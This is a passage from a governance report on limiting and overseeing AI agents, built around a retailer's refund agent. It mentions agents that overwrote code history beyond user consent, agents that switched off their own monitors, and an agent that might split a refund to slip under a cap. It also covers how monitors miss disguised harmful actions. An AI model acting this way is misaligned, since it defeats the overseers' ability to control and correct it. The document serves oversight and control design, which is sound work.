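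The insurance example assumes that a person makes the decision more accurate, which the experiments give some reason to doubt. The practice also sets no minimum for how many bad actions reviewers should catch, so a bank could follow it fully and still have reviewers who miss most of them, although the bank would be more likely to find out.

### What could replace approval?

A company that can't afford enough careful reviewers has other ways to control its agent. The table shows how four of them apply to the refund agent.

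| Control | How it works for refunds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A clerk checks 20 refunds an hour, chosen at random | It misses most rare errors |
| Later review | A clerk compares the day's refunds with warehouse scans | It comes too late once the money has left |
| Automatic blocking | The payment provider rejects refunds above $200 | It stops only what somebody anticipated |
| AI monitor | Another model checks each refund before it goes out | It may make the same mistakes as the agent |

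Sampling is good at finding widespread faults. If a model update makes every refund wrong, all 20 refunds in the sample will be wrong, and the clerk needs to recognise only one. If only one refund in 400 is wrong, the sample has a 5% chance of including it, and a clerk who catches 60% of errors has about a 3% chance of finding it. A clerk who doesn't know what the fault looks like will miss it in both cases.

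Later review lets the clerk see many actions together. One refund for a faulty kettle looks normal and 300 in an afternoon do not, but an employee who approves refunds one at a time might never see the pattern. But the clerk has to finish within the reversibility window, which closes at midnight for the retailer.

Automatic blocking doesn't depend on anyone's attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that first refuses dangerous actions, then approves low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, while people who had chosen "ask" approved 133 of 199. Yet participants chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules. Most people apparently prefer to decide later, when they are likely to say yes.

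The rules worked perfectly in that study because Yan had labelled each action by hand. When software had to work out what each tool could do, it let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. A fixed limit that needs no interpretation, such as the payment provider's $200 cap, is much more dependable.

### Can AI monitors do better than people?

An AI monitor can examine every action and does not get tired. The check in Claude Code blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted. It missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the human testers caught 6 of those. If the testers' misses had been independent of the AI's, they should have caught about 16. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the AI missed seem to have been hard for people too, so having a person approve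 whatever the monitor lets through may add little.

The monitor did less well on real misconduct. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and found that the monitor missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to tidy up code doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the code's history. Some of the cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so the set can't show whether the monitor does better than people. Anthropic advises against using the monitor in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

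The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. If a monitor for the refund agent had the same rate, it would raise between one and two false alarms an hour, few enough for a clerk to investigate each one properly. A monitor might therefore be most useful for choosing which actions people review. But refunds differ from coding, so the retailer would have to measure the rate for itself.

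Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. The monitor receives only what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do. A company can also choose a monitor from another supplier, which is less likely to have the same weaknesses as the agent. It can run the monitor where the agent can't switch it off, since OpenAI's agents switched off theirs.

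AI monitoring may become less reliable as agents improve, because a more capable agent could be better at making a harmful action look ordinary. A company should therefore retest its monitor whenever the agent's model changes.

### What makes approval meaningful?

Reviewers need enough time, though time alone may not help. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference must be the time it took to make the fix, so requiring everyone to wait ten minutes would not necessarily improve reviews. Participants who fixed the error also spent more of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures activity by counting clicks could therefore wrongly flag the best reviewers as idle.

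Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. When one participant was ordering a pizza with side dishes, the agent's log recorded three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two. The refund clerk faces the same risk if the approval screen shows only the agent's statement that a return has arrived, so the screen should show the warehouse scan.

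Clearer presentation is not enough to ensure that people catch an agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The sample was too small to rule out a modest improvement, but the study gives managers no reason to assume that a clearer display leads to better decisions.

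Reviewers' skill seems to matter more than their experience with AI agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that the retailer should choose reviewers who know about returns, even if they have never used an agent.

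Finally, reviewers must be able to refuse. A clerk has a reason to approve refunds if their bonus depends on the number processed, or if they must explain every refusal in writing but not approvals. None of these experiments varied the reviewers' incentives, so the Financial Stability Board's advice to reward good decisions is based more on common sense than on evidence about agents.

A company can measure all of this together by planting bad requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did. The retailer might add 100 fake refunds to the approval queue over a few months, each with a fault that a careful clerk could find, and ensure that no money is paid if one is approved. If the clerks catch 60, their true rate for faults of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The board would then have a measured value of *c* to consider alongside the claim that an employee approves every large refund.

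## How much may an agent do without validation?

If clerks catch only 60 of 100 planted requests, a board can't make an agent safe just by requiring more approvals. It also has to limit what the agent can do when nobody checks an action or somebody approves it without reading it.

The simplest limit is a sum of money per action, such as the retailer's $200 per refund. This guards against one large mistake, but the agent could still issue thousands of refunds under $200 in a day. An agent with access to the mailing list could tell 40,000 customers that the shop had cancelled their orders. Those emails cost almost nothing to send, so no dollar limit would stop them.

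A board therefore needs several measures. The limits in the table are invented ones for the retailer.

| Measure | Limit for the retailer's agents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money per action | $200 per refund | Many small refunds |
| Total per hour or day | $33,000 an hour | Harm that costs no money at first |
| Reversibility | No permanent deletion of business records | Damage that staff could undo but notice too late |
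| People affected | 2,000 customers a day | Serious harm to one customer |
| Sensitivity of data | No access to card details | Ordinary data that reveals a lot in bulk |
| Effects outside the company | No personal data sent to outsiders | Damage to the company's own systems |
| Length of unattended running | Eight hours | Anything that goes wrong quickly |

An action should need approval if it exceeds any one of these limits. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) instead combines the measures into a single score, for a platform that helps companies run chains of shops. The type of operation counts for 35% of the score, the number of objects it affects for 25%, whether it crosses between brands or sites for 25%, and how often similar tasks have failed for 15%. The most severe type of operation, performed on one object at one site, scores only about 0.35 out of 1 if similar tasks have never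 failed, even if that object is the customer database. The strictest tier starts above 0.60.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI asks companies to consider an agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. It suggests human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, but sets no numerical thresholds. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's 22 January announcement, calls the framework the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Singapore issued an updated version on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

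Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts in order: assessing and bounding the risks before deployment, human accountability, technical controls, and the responsibility of end users. Bounding the risks first makes sense, because a retailer that never gives its agent access to card details needs no rule about when the agent may use them. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

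### Why a cap on each action fails

Suppose a customer returns a $900 television, and the payment provider rejects the agent's refund because it exceeds the $200 cap. If the agent keeps trying, it may find that four refunds of $200 and one of $100 go through. The agent may not be trying to evade the rule, since an error message that reads "amount too large" could equally describe a technical limit on transfers.

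The provider can prevent this by applying the cap to the sum of all refunds on an order. A thief with 50 customer accounts could still collect $200 on each, so the retailer also needs a cap on total refunds across all customers.

A limit on each agent fails in a similar way. If the retailer starts five copies of its refund agent for the January rush, each can issue 400 refunds an hour, and the exposure rises from $240,000 to $1.2 million without anyone changing a limit. Some agents can also start other agents, so the retailer may not know how many it has. The limit should apply to the total leaving the account, no matter which people or agents are using it.

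### Deriving the limit from the board's tolerance

The retailer's board had set a tolerance of $250,000 for one incident. Suppose it now lowers this to $100,000. The refund agent's exposure is $240,000, which is the cap per refund times the refunds per hour times the detection time in hours. To find how far one of these has to fall, divide the tolerance by the others:

Cap per refund = $100,000 ÷ (400 × 3) = about $83

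Total refunds per hour = $100,000 ÷ 3 = about $33,000

Detection time = $100,000 ÷ ($200 × 400) = 1.25 hours, or 75 minutes

The three changes have the same effect on the formula but very different drawbacks. Suppose the agent issues 150 refunds worth $9,000 in total in a normal hour, and 30 of them are for between $83 and $200.

With an $83 cap, employees have to approve those 30 refunds an hour. At three minutes each, that is 90 minutes of work every hour, or one and a half reviewers at $40,000 a year. The cap also falls slightly short of its purpose, because in the worst case the reviewers approve 90 wrong refunds of $200 over the three hours, which raises the loss from $100,000 to $118,000.

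A limit of $33,000 an hour is more than three times what the agent normally pays out. It would delay legitimate refunds only on a few days after Christmas, when an employee might have to work late.

Faster detection is an intermediate option. The clerk now checks every two hours and has up to an hour to confirm a problem and stop the agent. Letting the clerk stop the agent before investigating might cut that hour to 15 minutes. With hourly checks, the clerk could then stop the agent within 75 minutes of a problem starting. This would double the number of checks, and every false alarm would halt all refunds.

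| Change | New limit | Rough yearly cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap | $83 per refund | $60,000 | Reviewers may approve wrong refunds |
| Limit the total | $33,000 an hour | $2,000 | Some customers wait in January |
| Detect faster | 75 minutes | $20,000 | The limit fails if the clerk is late |

If the fault still occurs once every two years, any of these changes lowers the expected loss from at most $120,000 a year to roughly $50,000. The lower cap would save barely more than it costs, while the hourly total would save far more. The payment provider can also count the larger refunds that employees approve towards the same total, so a careless reviewer can't push the loss above it.

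The limit on the hourly total should apply to any 60 minutes, not to each hour on the clock. If the count restarts on the hour, a faulty agent that starts at 10:35 can pay out $33,000 by 11:00, another $33,000 by 11:25, and the same amount again after 12:00 and after 13:00. That makes $132,000 by the time the clerk stops it at 13:35.

The calculation also has to include costs that follow from each action. If marketing's program still sends a $50 voucher after every refund for a faulty product, each wrong refund can cost the cap plus $50, so the cap would have to be $33 instead of $83.

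None of these changes limits the harm from a single command that deletes the customer database. For that, the retailer has to withhold the permission, require approval or keep a copy that the agent can't reach.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital had a limit on the right quantity, but nothing enforced it, and the firm lost more than $460 million as a result. Its software followed fixed rules and wasn't an AI agent, but it acted without human validation and much faster than staff could follow. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, issued when Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

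Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight updated this program for a New York Stock Exchange scheme starting on 1 August. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

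The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. It had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. The 2012 update reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and could not detect when to stop. In 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

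From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Senior staff then saw positions building in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second.

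Staff tried to repair the program by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but this activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC found that Knight had broken its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying. The SEC accepted that the wording was a mistake but still counted it as a violation. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first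 enforcement action under the rule.

Knight had also had a warning the year before. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that system without considering whether others could also send bad orders.

The market access rule is probably the best precedent for a limit on agents, because it requires a total limit for the whole firm and a control that acts before an order is sent. But a share order always has a price and a quantity, and the broker knows which systems send orders, whereas many of an agent's actions have no price and may go out through email, a database or another agent. Brokers can also sell most of what they buy by mistake, as Knight did, losing about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, while a retailer may lose the full amount of a wrong refund.

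### Older limits on spending and outages

Most large companies have a delegation-of-authority schedule, which lists who may commit the company and up to what amount. Companies could add rows for agents, and auditors would already know how to check them, but the limits set for people depend on people being slow. A manager who can approve up to $10,000 per contract signs perhaps three contracts a week, so many schedules set no limit on the total. Managers also know that splitting a purchase to get under their limit is misconduct and could get them fired.

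UK regulators require banks, insurers and some other financial firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service. This is the most disruption the firm could tolerate, measured at least in time. Since 31 March 2025 firms have had to be able to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. Boards would do well to assume, as this approach does, that the failure has already happened, so that nobody can dismiss it as unlikely. But the measure concerns services that stop, so it would not cover a refund agent that keeps running at full speed while paying the wrong people.

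Maximum tolerable downtime, a similar limit in IT planning, is the longest a process can be out of action before the harm becomes unacceptable. Harm from an outage usually grows with time, so a company can reduce it by recovering faster, whereas an agent can delete a database in a second. The concept is more useful for deciding how long an agent can stay switched off. If the retailer can manage two days without refunds, the clerk can reasonably stop the agent on suspicion alone.

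### Should every irreversible action need approval?

A simple rule would be that an agent may never do anything irreversible without human approval. The rule is easy to explain, doesn't depend on guesses about likelihood, and would require approval before an agent permanently destroyed data. It also focuses attention on the mistakes that a company can't correct.

Taken literally, though, the rule covers far too much. Nobody can unsend an email, and refunds become final at midnight, so employees would have to approve thousands of trivial actions and would soon stop reading the requests. The rule also leaves out reversible actions that do serious harm before anyone reverses them. OpenAI's agents switched off monitoring that staff could switch back on, but in the meantime the company was less able to see what the agents did.

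Making the action reversible is often better. The retailer could move deleted records to an archive for 30 days, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) similarly recommends that agents managing servers propose changes in a system that keeps a history, where people can review a change and later undo it.

Supporters of limits by exposure would consider only how much the company could lose. This saves reviewers from spending time on irreversible actions that risk little money, and it lets a board compare agents with other risks. But the loss estimate depends on accurate estimates of how fast the agent acts and how long the company takes to detect errors, and much harm has no reliable price. If an agent reveals one customer's pregnancy test to her family, the retailer may only have to give her a $50 voucher and an apology. To protect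 customers, a board needs a rule about the data as well as a dollar limit.

### Can an agent earn a higher limit?

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes giving agents more autonomy as they prove reliable, just as companies usually trust reliable employees with more money. The framework has four stages. An assisted agent only recommends, a collaborative one shares the work with people, a supervised one does limited tasks alone under review, and a governed one has wider freedom within rules that auditors can check. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the framework with an email agent but don't test it.

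Basing an agent's limits on its record avoids guesswork, but the evidence accumulates slowly. The retailer might want to let its agent issue refunds of up to $500 alone once it is confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. That would take about 3,000 refunds in a row without an error. At 100 such refunds a week, the test would last 30 weeks, and a supplier that updates its model every three months would have changed it twice by then. The retailer can shorten the wait by saving old cases and running them through each new model, although these won't include tricks that people invent later.

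A good record also affects only the likelihood of a loss, so the refund agent's exposure is the same after 3,000 correct refunds as before the first one. Evidence can therefore justify replacing approvals with lighter checks, as long as the exposure stays within the board's tolerance.

### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think certain agents should never act without human validation. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems. They recommend building agents that leave people some control, since these can offer many of the same benefits.

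They call a system "fully autonomous" if it can write and run its own code beyond any limits people set in advance. A coding agent with unrestricted access to a company's servers might qualify, but an invoice agent at autonomy level 5 wouldn't if it can only pay approved suppliers, even though nobody reviews its payments. Their argument therefore gives a board more reason to worry about agents that can create new abilities for themselves than about how many payments a clerk sees.

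Critics could object that risk doesn't always rise with autonomy. People make mistakes too, and a supervised agent with access to everything may be more dangerous than an unsupervised one that can only rename files. But this objection is strongest for agents whose tools are already restricted.

### What banks told the Financial Stability Board

Banks mostly accepted limits in principle but resisted uniform ones. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, proposes "escalation boundaries" that depend on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effects outside the firm. Some actions would be prohibited, some would need approval from one or two people, and others would need extra controls. The bank regards human approval as important for irreversible or high-impact actions, but argues that oversight need not always happen in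 real time and that spot checks may be enough for low-risk systems.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry group, asked the Financial Stability Board to avoid wording that might require human oversight in every case. For low-risk internal uses, GFMA considers automated alerts and independent tests more sustainable than manual reviews that add little. It also wants boards to focus on risk appetite and accountability rather than approve individual models.

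Both replies come from firms that would have to pay for the reviewers, but evidence that people review agents' requests poorly gives the replies some support. However, JPMorgan Chase offers no figures for its boundaries, which makes them hard to audit.

The final version, from October, seems to have partly accommodated them. DIGIT summarises the oversight practice as effective human supervision "proportionate to the risks, complexity and autonomy" of each use.

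### When waiting is more dangerous

Waiting for approval is a problem when the situation can change in the meantime, as in cyber defence, where the attacker keeps working. GFMA observes that advanced AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use by attackers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to gain control of several groups of servers.

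Suppose a security agent at the retailer detects a possible intruder at 2 a.m. An employee takes 40 minutes to wake up, log in and decide. If the intruder is real, each minute of waiting costs $2,000, or $80,000 in all. If it is a false alarm and the agent has already disconnected the server, the shop loses $500 a minute in sales until the employee reconnects it, or $20,000. With *p* as the chance that the alarm is real, the agent should act at once if:

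*p* × $80,000 > (1 − *p*) × $20,000

This holds whenever *p* is above 20%. A board that insisted on approval for every action would be choosing the larger loss.

The argument holds only if the action is quick to undo and limited in scale. GFMA warns that installing a security fix immediately can cause operational problems, and attackers who know about the rule could set off false alarms to make the agent shut the shop. The retailer could let its agent disconnect up to three servers at once and require approval for a fourth. Deleting the suspicious files would still need approval, partly because investigators may need them as evidence.

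### What should an agent never do?

Some actions should be prohibited whatever the calculation shows, most clearly those that would make the calculation itself worthless. If an agent can raise its own cap or switch off its monitor, the cap no longer limits it or the detection time is no longer known. No agent should therefore be able to change its own permissions, limits or logs, disable monitoring, delete backups or approve another agent's actions.

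Podala Narasimha draws another rule from an idea that the programmer Simon Willison popularised and Meta turned into its "Agents Rule of Two". To do serious harm, an agent usually needs to have untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and the ability to communicate with outsiders or change something. An agent should therefore not have all three in the same session without human approval. A refund agent that reads customers' messages and issues payments has all three. The retailer could remove the untrusted input by giving the agent only order numbers and warehouse scans, which costs much less than hiring reviewers.

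Prohibitions need precise wording, because an agent may do something almost as bad that the wording doesn't cover. One of Podala Narasimha's sample rules stops agents from reducing the number of running copies of a program to zero. An agent could still cut 50 copies to one, which might also bring down a busy website.

### A model tolerance statement

The following statement puts these limits in a form that the retailer's board could adopt. Other companies would need different figures.

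**Tolerance for unvalidated actions by AI agents**

1. No single incident may cause a direct loss of more than $100,000. Agents that share a model, an account or a supplier count together. Actions that an employee approved by mistake count too.
2. An employee must approve any action that pays out more than $200, sends personal data outside the company or permanently deletes a business record. The same applies once agents have contacted 2,000 customers in a day.
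3. No agent may change its own permissions, limits or logs, switch off monitoring, delete backups or approve another agent's action. Managers may not grant exceptions.
4. No agent may run for more than eight hours until an employee has checked its work and restarted it.
5. Silence does not count as approval. Agents may take protective actions at once only if they appear on a list that the board has approved.
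6. Managers may change other limits while the exposure stays within $100,000. The risk team tests this figure independently of the agent's owner.
7. The chief executive tells the board within 24 hours about any loss above $25,000 and any agent that gets around a control.
8. This statement lapses after 12 months unless the board renews it.

The first point covers only direct losses, so the board should choose a figure that leaves room for legal fees, repairs and apologies. The restart in point 4 limits the damage from a forgotten agent, because the agent stops even if nobody notices a problem. The board's decision likewise lapses on its expiry date.

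The statement lets managers set the hourly total, since they will understand the payment system better than the board. An auditor could still use the statement to check that the total exists, that it covers every agent using the account, and that refunds stop when they reach it.

### Allow, deny or hold

A tolerance statement in a policy folder is no better than Knight's $2 million limit. To enforce it, the company has to route each action through software that can allow it, deny it or hold it for a person. Here is how this might work for the retailer's agents:

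| Request | Decision | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 | Allow | No answer needed |
| Refund $450 | Hold | Refuse after one working day and tell customer service |
| Issue a refund that would take the hourly total above $33,000 | Hold | Issue it when the total has room again |
| Email 3,000 customers | Hold | Refuse after four hours |
| Disconnect one server during a suspected break-in | Allow, and wake someone | Keep the server disconnected and call a second person |
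| Raise the refund cap | Deny | No answer needed |

Pan and Hou's platform does this with a gateway, the only route by which its agents can affect anything outside. The gateway checks a request's format, the user's permissions, which shop or brand it concerns, its risk and whether it duplicates an earlier request. It holds medium- and high-risk actions for a person to validate. Requests stay on hold if the system restarts, so an agent can't bypass validation by crashing.

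The developers report that 55% of tasks go through the lightest level of checking. Matching the checks to each task's risk cut running costs by 58% compared with applying every check to every task, and it made no difference to safety. The rate of unreviewed risky errors was 0.5%. These figures come from the developers' own platform, so another company would have to measure its own.

A task on this platform can move to a stricter tier at any time, but the agent doing the work can't move it back. This is a good rule, but the controller that can move it back is itself an AI agent. Someone should also test such rules, because the platform's formula, as printed, starts every task that changes data at the middle tier or lower, even one that changes hundreds of shops at once, while the accompanying text reserves the top tier for large changes.

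*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine that attaches obligations to its decisions, such as getting a person's approval or writing an audit record. The retailer could use such an engine to allow a refund only if the system also records the warehouse scan. Raghav and colleagues work for a company that sells agent software, and their paper proposes a design and a way to evaluate it.

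How well a limit on an agent holds depends on where the company enforces it. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, and so doesn't count an instruction to the model as a safeguard. The proposed design is for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. Kubernetes itself blocks an agent's request to delete a program, even if the agent bypasses the gateway or the rule fails to run. But the sample rule applies only to agents' accounts, so an agent that steals an administrator's password would escape it. The company also has to keep such passwords out of the agent's reach. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works.

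An action held for approval can be delayed because the person who should answer may be asleep. Pan and Hou's gateway keeps the request until somebody responds, which is safe for the company's money but not always for its customers. Suppose a clerk refunds a customer by phone on Tuesday, and on Friday a colleague approves the agent's refund request for the same order. The gateway detects repeated requests within one task but may not link this one to the phone refund. Held actions should therefore expire, and the system should check the facts again when someone approves them.

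The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits. JPMorgan Chase suggests that agents should be able to pause, return to a known safe state or pass the work to a person, and should avoid repeated attempts that make an error worse. The refund agent, for example, could leave the order untouched and move on to the next one.

A growing queue of approval requests is a warning sign. If the agent normally sends five refunds an hour for approval and suddenly sends 50, the most likely explanation is a fault or an attack, and a tired clerk may approve them all to clear the screen. The retailer could set the system to stop the agent when 20 requests are waiting. The clerk would then find out why there are so many before reviewing any of the refunds.

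## When do the CISO and general counsel review, and what do they record?

The retailer's $100,000 limit assumes that a clerk stops a faulty agent within three hours. If the clerk's shift changes or the deputy forgets the password for the off switch, the limit no longer holds, even though the figure in the documents stays the same. Someone therefore has to keep testing such assumptions and record what the company decided, and much of that work falls to the CISO and the general counsel.

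### Dividing the work

The CISO tests whether the agent can do only what the company intended and whether staff can stop it. The general counsel tests whether the company may let the agent do those things, and who pays if it goes wrong. For the refund agent, their tests might look like this:

| Reviewer | Subject | Test |
|---|---|---|
| CISO | Permissions | Try to change a customer's card details from the agent's account. The attempt should fail. |
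| CISO | Credentials | List every password and key the agent holds, and check that nobody else uses them. |
| CISO | Logs | Pick 20 refunds from the payment provider's records and find each one in the agent's log. Then try to edit the log from the agent's account. |
| CISO | Detection time | Send faulty refunds to a company-owned card without warning the clerk, and time how long the agent keeps running. |
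| CISO | Means of stopping | Have the deputy switch the agent off, and check that refunds already in the queue stop too. |
| General counsel | Legal authority | Check who approved the agent and what it may promise customers. |
| General counsel | Contracts | Check whether the supplier must announce model changes and whether the insurer covers refunds that no employee approved. |
| General counsel | Liability | Compare the most the supplier would pay for a fault with the agent's exposure. |
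| General counsel | Disclosure | List who must hear about an incident, and how soon. |
| General counsel | Evidence | Ask for all the agent's records from one day last month, including the supplier's copies. |

Most of the CISO's tests are familiar. NACD and the Internet Security Alliance's *AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), a supplement to a handbook for company directors, points out that security teams have managed access control and logging for decades, and that these controls also reduce many AI risks unrelated to security. Detection time needs more thought because security teams usually measure how quickly they notice an intruder, and an agent that refunds the wrong orders using its own valid permissions may not set off any alarm.

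CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026) advises CISOs to give every agent an owner, permissions and logs, and to require stronger approval, monitoring and rollback as autonomy increases. More than 30 CISOs worked on it in weekly meetings, according to *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026). The toolkit's 90-day plan is sensible, except that companies begin pilots in the second month, while they are still setting up their logs. The logs should come first, since an agent is most likely to do something unexpected in early pilots.

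The general counsel's tests can reveal costs an engineer wouldn't look for. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to $20,000, the retailer would bear at least $80,000 of a $100,000 loss. Promises to customers can also create costs. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* advises companies to involve their lawyers before they build an agent, because gaps are harder to fix once the main design choices are made. The advice is reasonable, though Deloitte sells legal services. A lawyer who first sees the refund agent on launch day can't easily add a contract term that requires notice of model updates.

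### What must they decide together?

Some decisions need both officers because each has only half of the relevant information:

- **Whether to report an incident.** The CISO knows what the agent did, and the general counsel knows which laws apply.
- **Whether to restore a system or copy it first.** The CISO may want a clean server within minutes, while the general counsel wants the evidence. They could agree in advance to copy it first unless the damage is continuing.
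- **How long to keep logs.** Investigators benefit from long retention, but the logs contain customers' messages, which privacy law may require the company to delete. A lawsuit can then forbid deletion.
- **What the company tells outsiders about its agents.** If the website promises that an employee reviews every large refund, and the CISO finds that clerks spend nine seconds on each, the general counsel needs to know.

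When the CISO and general counsel disagree, the stricter position should apply at first, so either can block a new agent or stop a running one. But both have reasons to be too cautious, so this veto should expire. After five working days, the head of the independent risk function could decide disputes where the exposure is within the board's tolerance, and the rest would go to the board's risk committee.

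The chief executive could settle disputes faster but often benefits from the money the agent saves. In a company too small to have a separate risk function, the chief executive may have to settle them anyway, and should then report each decision to the directors. Nobody should overrule a general counsel who concludes that an action is clearly illegal, though the company can get a second legal opinion.

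### A review calendar

| When | Who reviews | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | The owner, the CISO and the general counsel | It is easier to withhold a permission than to remove one that staff rely on |
| Monthly | The owner of each agent that can pay, delete, publish or change records | Small changes add up, and logs may not last until the next quarter |
| Quarterly | The CISO and general counsel, who report to a board committee | Three months is long enough to show a trend and short enough to act on it |
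| Yearly | The board, which resets the tolerance | The company's cash, insurance and legal duties have changed |
| After a listed event | Whoever the list names | The agent or its surroundings have changed since the last review |

If someone can add a wrong permission on any day, reviewers who check monthly will find it after about 15 days on average, compared with about 45 days for quarterly reviews and six months for yearly ones. At half an hour per agent, a retailer with 40 agents that can make changes would spend 20 hours a month on these monthly reviews. An agent that only reads product manuals can wait for the quarterly review.

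Owners have a reason to find nothing wrong, so the CISO should repeat a few of their reviews each quarter, chosen at random.

CyberRisk Alliance suggests that the quarterly report cover topics such as high-risk uses, dependence on suppliers, incident trends, policy exceptions and business value. The retailer should add the numbers its limit depends on: the largest exposure, the detection time in the latest test, and the share of planted bad requests that clerks caught. The report should also list overdue reviews, because otherwise a committee can't tell whether an agent passed its review or never had one.

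Resetting the limit each year guards against gradual changes that nobody chose. NACD and the Internet Security Alliance warn that eagerness to use AI can implicitly raise a company's risk tolerance. Directors who ask only whether last year's limit caused trouble will tend to keep or raise it. They should ask how much they would be willing to lose if they were setting the limit for the first time today.

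The retailer's tolerance statement should specify that if it lapses, the agents lose their authority to act without human validation. Otherwise, a forgotten renewal might remove the limits and leave the agents running.

### Which dates does the law fix?

A company can choose most of this calendar for itself. The table separates legal deadlines from advice.

| Timing | Who it covers | What they do | Status |
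|---|---|---|---|
| By 15 April each year | Financial firms licensed in New York | The top executive and the CISO certify compliance or admit gaps | Law (Part 500) |
| At least yearly | The same firms | The CISO reports to the board in writing; staff review access, update the risk assessment and test incident plans | Law (Part 500) |
| Within 72 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred | The same firms | Notify the regulator | Law (Part 500) |
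| Within four business days of finding a cyber incident material | Companies that file US domestic reports with the SEC | Disclose it publicly | Law (SEC) |
| In each annual report | The same companies | Describe how the board and managers oversee cyber risk | Law (SEC) |
| At least yearly, and after a major incident | Most financial firms in the EU | Review the framework for technology risk | Law (DORA) |
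| At least every three years, and within 45 days of a material change | Businesses under California's privacy law that automate decisions such as hiring or lending | Review the risk assessment | Law |
| Quarterly or at milestones | Any company | Review how it governs its agents | Deloitte's advice |
| Monthly | Any company | Check agents that can change things | A suggestion, with no rule behind it |

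None of these laws sets a date for reviewing AI agents specifically. California's comes closest, but an agent that only issues refunds would probably fall outside its rules on automated decisions. Brokers must also certify their trading controls each year under the market access rule, whether or not an agent places the orders.

### New York's Part 500

Part 500 is New York's cybersecurity regulation for businesses licensed under its banking, insurance and financial services laws. The New York Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) requires the CISO's yearly report to cover material risks, significant incidents, the programme's overall effectiveness and plans to fix serious weaknesses. The CISO must also report major changes and incidents promptly. Some small firms are exempt from the reporting duty, including those with fewer than 20 employees and contractors.

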